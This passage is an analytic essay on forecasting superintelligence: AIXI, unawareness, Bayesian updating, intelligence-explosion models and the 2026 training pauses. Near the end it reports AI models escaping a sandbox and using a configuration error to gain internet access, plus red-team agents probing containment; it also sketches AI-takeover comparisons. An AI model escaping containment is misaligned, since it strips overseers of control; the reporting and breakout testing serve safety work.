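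Limits from computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, are harder to apply. For many problems, every known method that guarantees the best answer may take exponentially longer as the problem grows. A van that must visit 20 towns, starting and ending in one of them, has about 60 million billion possible routes. But these limits usually concern the worst cases, and delivery firms routinely find very good routes.

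Some of the limits are conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis states roughly that no algorithm can solve certain problems in less than exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent work by AI systems. If one proves correct, forecasters who relied on the hypothesis will have made the mistake Popper described of treating today's knowledge as final.

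The most general limit is on intelligence itself. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent, on the Legg–Hutter measure, which is behind DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in. Before it has any evidence, it gives each world a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that would generate that world, so a world that needs a program ten bits longer starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI revises the weights as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all the worlds.

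No computer can run AIXI, so every real system falls short of it. But most computable worlds are nothing like ours, and Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tasks. A system's distance from AIXI would therefore not measure how well it could run a hospital.

Genewein and colleagues concede that none of these limits easily settles whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of the 1700s. Even a definite answer would leave most social questions open. A cure for ageing, for example, might be a cheap pill or a treatment that costs a million dollars a year, and the two would affect pensions, families and political power very differently. The effects would also depend on who owned the patent and whether governments raised the retirement age.

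### Lists that leave something out

AIXI starts with a list of every computable world, so the true world is on the list if it is computable. No human forecaster has this advantage, because people consider far fewer possibilities.

Unawareness means that a forecaster's list of possible outcomes omits some that could occur. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without more research or reflection. Someone may therefore be unaware of a possibility because nobody has the concept, or because she has temporarily forgotten it.

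One example is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Scientists had already discovered that human activity might warm the climate, but this played no part in the decision. The Icelanders probably chose well, but without knowing one of the best reasons to choose hydropower.

Unawareness means that some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. In ordinary uncertainty, people know both the outcomes and their probabilities, as when someone rolls a fair die. In deep uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but dispute the probabilities, as economists do when they disagree about whether AI will raise or lower wages. Better data might bring those economists closer together, but nobody collects data about an outcome that nobody has thought of. A forecast can fail because of one missing outcome, even if some philosophers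 are wrong to claim that the long-run effects of all our acts are unknowable.

A list of possible outcomes can be too coarse even when none is missing. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat, who has considered only whether her rent will go up. When she realises that her landlord might sell, she adds a possibility to her list. When she hears that interest rates may rise, she has to split the possibilities already on it, because rates could rise whether or not her rent does. Similarly, the scenario "most people live on public payments" includes both societies where those people can still vote the government out and societies where they can't. Adding "something else" to a list covers missing outcomes, but it doesn't separate the different cases within a listed one.

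### Learning from evidence with an incomplete list

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives three scenarios for 2045 a total probability of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for "something else". In 2032 she learns that the employment rate of people under 25 has fallen by ten percentage points. To update her forecast, she needs to know how likely that fall would be under each scenario.

| Scenario for 2045 | Probability before | Chance of the fall | Product |
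|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI spreads and most people keep paid work | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Advanced AI spreads and most people live on public payments | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Governments keep advanced AI out of general use | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Something else | 0.20 | x | 0.20x |

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a scenario is its product divided by the sum of all the products. For the scenario with public payments, this is

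0.15 / (0.22 + 0.2x)

If x is 0, the scenario's probability is 0.68. If x is 1, it is 0.36. The scenario has become more likely in both cases, but its probability exceeds 0.5 only if x is below 0.4. The probability of "something else" could be anything from 0 to 0.48.

The forecaster has no way to work out x. She could estimate the other chances by thinking through how each scenario would unfold, but she can't do this for scenarios she hasn't imagined, and "something else" is a mixture of many of these in unknown proportions. A vague category is easier to handle when there are past cases to count. When a smoke alarm goes off, for example, "no fire" covers burnt toast, steam and a faulty sensor, but the owner can count past false alarms. The forecaster has no similar record of youth employment in scenarios she hasn't imagined.

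The starting figure of 0.2 is almost as hard to justify. Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to be missing something, such as the first worldwide use of an untried technology. This is a good reason to give "something else" a large share in a forecast about superintelligence, but it does not settle whether that share should be 0.2 or 0.5.

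### Proposed repairs

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest giving "something else" no definite numbers. The forecaster can still compare the listed scenarios, because x cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Before the fall in employment, the scenario with public payments was 0.625 times as likely as the one in which most people keep paid work. Afterwards it is 3.75 times as likely.

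This method can strongly favour one scenario over another when both are wrong. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella and all five test positive. She had considered two hypotheses, on which each dish had either a 20 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of testing positive. The evidence favours the 20 per cent hypothesis by 3.2 million to one. But even on that hypothesis, the chance of five positives was only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so she begins to suspect that her testing kit is contaminated. A forecaster can likewise look for new scenarios when all the listed ones fit the evidence badly. But she then has to decide how likely the new scenario was before the evidence that made her think of it, and with hindsight she will be tempted to put the figure too high.

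The economists Karni and Vierø proposed that when a forecaster learns of a new scenario, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a colleague suggests a scenario in which people keep their jobs but AI systems make most of the important decisions in companies and governments. Under this rule, the forecaster's three original scenarios stay in the ratio 8 to 5 to 3. That seems wrong, because she may realise that she found the scenario with paid work plausible only because she assumed people would stay in charge. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use counterexamples to argue that rationality does not generally require keeping the old ratios.

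Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers similar counterexamples by dividing the change into two stages. The forecaster first works out how the new possibility alters her list, then extends her probabilities to it. This would make her notice that the new scenario overlaps with an old one, but she would still need a rule for setting the probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains people's responses to new possibilities much less than their responses to new evidence. If so, two reasonable forecasters could agree on everything beforehand, hear the same new idea and then make different forecasts.

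The forecaster could instead take the new scenario's probability out of "something else" without changing the other figures. But if each new idea takes half of what remains, "something else" falls from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and then 0.025, and later ideas start with almost no probability. The philosopher John Earman raised this objection about new scientific theories. It is more serious if AI speeds up discovery, because a run of surprises is a reason to expect more of them. She would probably do better to raise the probability of "something else" after each surprise, although there is no rule for how much.

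Philosophers also disagree about whether "something else" makes sense as a category. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can have in mind all the other ways the world might be, and accept only a narrower category for what a person suspects she has missed. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the broader category and holds that becoming aware of something new means drawing finer distinctions. Even if she is right, the forecaster still needs a value for x.

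People sometimes have to act without knowing every possible outcome. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Suppose the cases a government has listed have a total probability of 0.8, and it expects a gain of 10 units over doing nothing in each of them. If it expects an average loss of 50 in the remaining cases, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, and it should refuse. If it expects an average loss of 30, the expected value is +2, and it should go ahead. Steele and Stefánsson show that refusing because of unlisted outcomes is consistent with standard decision theory, and that an observer could infer from the government's choices how bad it expects those outcomes to be. But this doesn't help a minister who has not yet decided, because she has no choice to infer from and no evidence that the loss would be 50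 rather than 30.

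## Which past changes are a guide, and how fast the next one could come

A government that cannot list every outcome can still look at what happened in similar cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate what will happen. Every case belongs to many classes. A 22-year-old who has never had an accident belongs both with young drivers, who crash often, and with drivers who have clean records, who seldom do. An insurer can look up the crash rate for young drivers with clean records, because thousands of them have bought policies. There have been no earlier superintelligences, so forecasters have to choose among less similar cases, and they disagree about which ones to use.

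### Electricity, farming and the rise of humans

The history of electricity suggests that AI will take decades to change an economy. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not reach half until about 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factory design. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor, driving the same shafts and belts, gained little. The large gains went to owners who gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Offices likewise bought computers for decades before American productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Applying this history to AI assumes that people will have to reorganise their work before AI is worth much to them, and that AI won't do most of the reorganising.

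The agricultural and industrial revolutions suggest that the growth rate itself could jump. Hanson has estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, and that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and then 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

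Two jumps are a tiny sample, and estimates of ancient populations are rough, so the pattern would deserve little weight without a mechanism to explain it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people. This loop weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children. The comparison with AI assumes that AI will restore the loop, because companies can spend the profits from AI workers on more of them.

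One possible guide is the rise of humans over other species. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Similarly, a more intelligent AI might one day decide what happens to people. This assumes that humans owe their power to intelligence rather than to numbers or accumulated culture, and that AI systems will pursue aims of their own. The comparison also leaves out that people can design AI systems and test them before release, an advantage gorillas did not have over humans.

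More than one of these comparisons could hold, because they concern different things. Research at an AI company might speed up tenfold while hospitals take decades to reorganise. But a forecaster who gives weight to several comparisons shouldn't simply average the forecasts they imply. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance to economic growth of 3 per cent a year and a 20 per cent chance to growth of 30 per cent. After ten years the economy would be 1.3 times its present size in the first case and 13.8 times in the second. The weighted average is 3.8 times, which she doesn't expect in either case.

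### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on a comparison between AI and electricity. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and institutions change. They don't mean that those effects will be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

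They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to adopt those products, and the slower work of reorganising jobs around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Where mistakes can kill, users rightly demand evidence before they rely on a machine. One of their examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also think AI systems can learn many skills only through practice in real settings, as self-driving cars did, and that this practice is slow and sometimes dangerous.

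Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence by itself confers power. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but can do vastly more because they have better tools. An AI system that wanted power would have to compete with people who had AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI systems. In a September 2025 guide to their view, they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

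The economist Ben Jones similarly argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. For the same reason, he thinks AI that can do many kinds of task would matter more than AI that is superhuman at a few.

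All this is good evidence about hospitals, factories and government offices, but weaker evidence about the companies that build AI. Those companies understand the technology, don't need a regulator's permission to use it on their own code, and can lose their position to a competitor that uses it better. So the history of electricity could be an accurate guide to most of the economy but a poor one to AI research, where the argument for explosive growth begins.

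### The argument for explosive growth

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good called the resulting rapid growth in AI capability an intelligence explosion.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) presents a modern version of the argument. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a better program can be used to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas making new chips requires factories that take years to build.

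Chan and colleagues also estimate how many researchers a company could add by running AI systems. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers working a full day. Chan and colleagues allow for this figure being ten times too high or too low, but even the low end is 2 million, compared with the thousands of people whom leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will exist and will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

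Rapid progress in software could spread to the rest of the economy through reinvested revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop is slower than the one in software, but it can raise growth even if discoveries in software become harder to make.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Whether progress speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly discoveries become harder. Let K be all the research done so far, and suppose that AI capability A grows as

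A = K^r

where r measures the return to research. Each time K doubles, A is multiplied by 2^r, so if r is 1, capability doubles whenever cumulative research does. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to A.

To double A, the AI systems must multiply K by 2^(1/r). The next doubling must multiply K by the same factor again from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. But the AI systems are now twice as capable and work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

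2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
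| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would raise capability about a thousandfold, which would take about three years with r at 1.2 and nearly 27 years with r at 0.7. With r at 1.2, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many of them would take only 9.2 times as long as the first. Capability can't become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate at some point.

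Chan and colleagues report Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, based on historical data. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values both above and below 1. The measurements are also crude, because Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each area.

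Chan and colleagues use the central values of two parameters to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation. λ measures how much the pace of research rises when more researchers work at once, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. With averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

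A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. This is odd because researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, and Ord notes that economists normally assume λ is at most 1. If we keep r the same but set λ to 1, as in the simpler model above, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster. This more cautious assumption delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, whereas an r below 1 would.

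### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until it was far more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth is so unusual that its defenders need strong evidence for it, and that they have offered little.

One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so r was about 5 by that measure. A field can therefore meet the condition for acceleration even when discoveries require much more research effort than before. This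 value of r doesn't transfer directly to AI software, because Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when only labour grows.

Thorstad also observes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in areas such as chess and weather forecasting has improved only about linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, even explosive growth in computing would bring modest gains. Ord's discussion of measurement suggests, in reply, that the shape of such a trend depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo points, but every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but provides none for his opponents, who could likewise choose a scale that shows an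 explosion. Forecasting societal impact requires knowing what a more capable system could do for a hospital or an army, which neither scale measures.

Thorstad also argues that physical limits and bottlenecks will stop the growth. Ord agrees that growth will stop, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite. He replies that an accelerating curve can still describe part of a process very well, as an exponential curve describes the start of an epidemic. If AI improved a thousandfold before reaching a limit, the limit would do little to help a government that had to absorb ten years of change in one.

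The demand for strong evidence is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates for which forecasters now use them. That is a good reason not to be confident of an explosion, but a much weaker reason to give it a negligible probability, because the assumption that r is below 1 is no better supported.

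### Compute, experiments and the length of the loop

Millions of AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas, and experiments already use a great deal of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If every idea takes a fixed amount of computation to test, extra researchers will soon have to wait for computers, but this matters less if they can think harder and run fewer or smaller experiments.

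Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that an explosion from software alone is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of computers limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

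The estimates of r may also be too high, because AI companies were rapidly adding computers during the period the estimates cover. Some software improvements help only when developers have enough hardware to use them on a large scale. Attributing the whole gain to research would therefore overstate what research could do with a fixed number of computers.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing. If AI reduces the computing needed for one to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further gains require improving the other. They expect growth spurts like this, with the fastest gains where a computer can easily check the result. Similarly, AI systems might become superhuman at programming and mathematics, and so speed up AI research, while remaining mediocre at work that is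 harder to check. In that case, software could improve explosively without explosive economic growth.

Even with plenty of computers, each turn of the loop takes time. The model above treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system cannot use a better successor until someone has trained it, and large training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that if every turn takes at least some fixed amount of time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each turn adds. A minimum of three months would allow at most forty turns in ten years. But growth could still be faster than exponential. If capability doubled on the first turn, quadrupled on the second and rose eightfold on the third, the three turns would multiply it by 64.

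Ord thinks a likely course is that AI shortens the loop to some minimum length. The growth rate would rise while the loop shortened, stay high for a time, then fall as capability approached a ceiling. A forecaster who saw growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months could therefore conclude that progress was accelerating, but not that it was heading for infinity.

### Evidence from 2026

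The best current attempt to measure the feedback comes from Cunningham and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated September 2026. They ask whether AI would keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and computers stopped growing. This allows for people doing part of the research, which the simple model does not. The condition is that three quantities multiplied together exceed 1:

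- the return to research, which they take to be 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability, which nobody has measured well;
- the increase in capability from better algorithms, about 6.5 when they measure capability with an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

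The unmeasured quantity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must make AI research more than about 15 per cent more productive. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than one released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

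This result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the feedback would already sustain itself if the staff's estimate were right. Another of their figures, 2.5 times a year for the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. In a note published by METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues believe newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so theirs is not an independent finding.

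Taken at face value, the calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor for now, since progress would not keep accelerating without more people and computers. But each new point of capability seems to contribute more than the last, as someone who expected an explosion would predict.

AI companies' own figures show rapid change in how they work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code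 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A company chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 by late August.

These figures are good evidence that AI companies have adopted their own products far faster than factories adopted electric motors, but poor evidence of how much faster research is going, because they measure lines of code and spending rather than discoveries. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the experiment is still a reason for caution about the fourfold figure, which also comes from people judging their own work.

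Fast progress would not settle the question either. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derives a similar threshold, based on the ratio of how much an improvement raises research productivity to how much harder it makes the next improvement. A company can progress quickly with a ratio below 1 by hiring more people and buying more computers, and its progress may look no different just after the ratio passes 1.

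Measuring one company at a time could also miss that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company reaches 1 alone, but each improvement leads to 1.1 across the two, so improvements compound. Cunningham's calculation uses figures for individual companies and for the whole field but doesn't model this exchange.

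Outside the AI companies, the evidence so far fits the history of electricity. The US Census Bureau found that 5.4 per cent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in February 2024, up from 3.7 per cent five months earlier. Those figures are too old to describe present use, but they show that most firms found no immediate use for chatbots that had been available for over a year. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

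Those answers support Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change in ordinary firms. They have little bearing on whether an explosion will begin, because it would start inside a few AI companies, and executives elsewhere would have no special knowledge of it. If it did begin, construction and politics could still slow it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

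## Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI, like AI itself, affect what people build and what governments do. If ministers and investors believe a forecast of explosive growth, they will act on it, and the growth may then come sooner, later or not at all.

Reflexivity is the tendency of a published forecast to change the events it is about. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less so. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

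*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference between self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts to how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be jammed. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors who withdraw their savings because they expect a run on the bank. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker.

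Many outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on choices that nobody has made yet, such as how members of a parliament will vote on an AI law next year. This is true even if the forecast is kept secret. Reflexivity is a separate difficulty that arises only if the members hear about the forecast. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones.

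### When a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 by showing that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of her own announcement. Herbert Simon made the same reply that year in a paper on election forecasts.

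If a forecaster announces a probability q, and R(q) is the true probability once people have responded, the announcement is correct when R(q) = q. On a graph of R(q) against q, this happens wherever the curve meets the diagonal. Since R(q) is always between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the diagonal at q = 0 and ends on or below it at q = 1. If R is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one value of q would be a correct announcement.

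Suppose the event is a serious AI accident in the next five years, and people take more care when they hear a higher figure, so that the true probability is 0.4 − 0.3q. A correct announcement satisfies

q = 0.4 − 0.3q

which gives q = 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. A forecaster who ignored her own influence and announced 0.4 would be wrong, because the true probability would fall to 0.28. If she then announced 0.28, it would rise to 0.316. Each correction leaves an error 0.3 times as large as the last, so she would soon arrive at 0.31 by trial and error. This works because the response is mild. If the true probability fell by more than one point for every point she announced, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before. A correct announcement would still exist, but she would have to calculate it.

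Suppose instead that a government does nothing until the announced probability q reaches 0.2, and then imposes strict rules. The true probability is 0.4 if q is below 0.2 and 0.1 otherwise. Every announcement below 0.2 is too low, and every announcement of 0.2 or more is too high. No announcement is correct, even if the forecaster knows exactly what the government will do.

The usefulness of the 1954 result therefore depends on how often people respond smoothly. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think they rarely do, which seems too strong for large groups. If millions of households have different thresholds for acting, their combined response will be nearly smooth, and a forecast can be nearly correct. But a few companies and governments make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and their response jumps when they switch between allowing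 a model and banning it.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster needs to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

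*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can cope with jumps by choosing their announcements partly at random. In the example of the strict rules, a forecaster with many similar cases could announce just under 0.2 in a third of them and exactly 0.2 in the rest. Accidents would then happen in 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, or 20 per cent overall, as announced. But the risk in any particular case would be either 40 or 10 per cent, and her forecasts would not usefully indicate which. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can match outcomes in this way yet explain none of the variation in them. The method also requires many trials, so it doesn't suit the arrival of the first superintelligence, which can happen only once.

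More than one forecast can also be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and if the system announces a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run, that becomes the true chance. The system could therefore be accurate by announcing 10 per cent, which would probably save the bank, or 90 per cent, which would probably ruin it. Aiming for accuracy gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

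Rewarding accuracy can even encourage exaggeration. A common scoring method squares the difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. When a forecast has no effect on the event, the forecaster expects to score best by announcing what she believes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this generally fails when the forecast does have an effect. In the accident example, she would expect to score best by announcing about 0.34, although the true probability would then be about 0.30. Exaggerating improves her expected score because the stronger warning makes accidents rarer and therefore easier to predict.

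### Whether warnings bring caution or a race

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows which way people will respond, but with AI, people dispute even the direction of the response. A warning that superintelligence is close and dangerous might persuade one government to regulate it and another to build it first. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a race to build it, and readers may want either to stop that race or to win it.

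If warnings raised the risk of an accident as strongly as they lowered it in the earlier example, the true probability would be 0.4 + 0.3q. The correct announcement would be 0.57 instead of 0.31. A forecaster who couldn't tell which response to expect might announce 0.44, halfway between the two, and be wrong either way.

Forecasts of rapid progress can also help bring it about by attracting money and talent. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

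Warnings about AI have reached politicians. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament a warning about extinction from AI (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the warning, also helped draft a Californian bill to require safety tests, but the governor vetoed it. Neither case shows whether the warnings made a catastrophe more or less likely.

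### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A day later, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. But the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body to test such models.

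On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed almost at once and Elon Musk expressed support, but President Trump was sceptical about slowing down. Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that the major laboratories rarely agree on something so important, and that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

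OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

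Anthropic's delay in November looks more like a response to a forecast. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher safety standard than it had reached so far, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

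Amodei also wanted Congress to require such caution. Among other things, he proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. This would lengthen each cycle of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

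Both of OpenAI's pauses followed events that could explain them without a forecast. Anthropic acted on an expectation about a model it had not yet trained. But its decision came after months of incidents at AI companies, and Anthropic itself is the source of the claim that none of them caused it. There is also little evidence that one company's caution quickly slows the others. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which suggests that its rivals kept working.

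If Congress passes a law like Amodei's and no catastrophe follows, people who predicted one will look mistaken, even if the law prevented it. Palacio-Vera notes that a self-defeating prediction can fail even though the theory behind it was correct, and a self-fulfilling one can come true even though the theory was false. Whether such forecasts come true is therefore poor evidence of how well the forecasters understood the danger.

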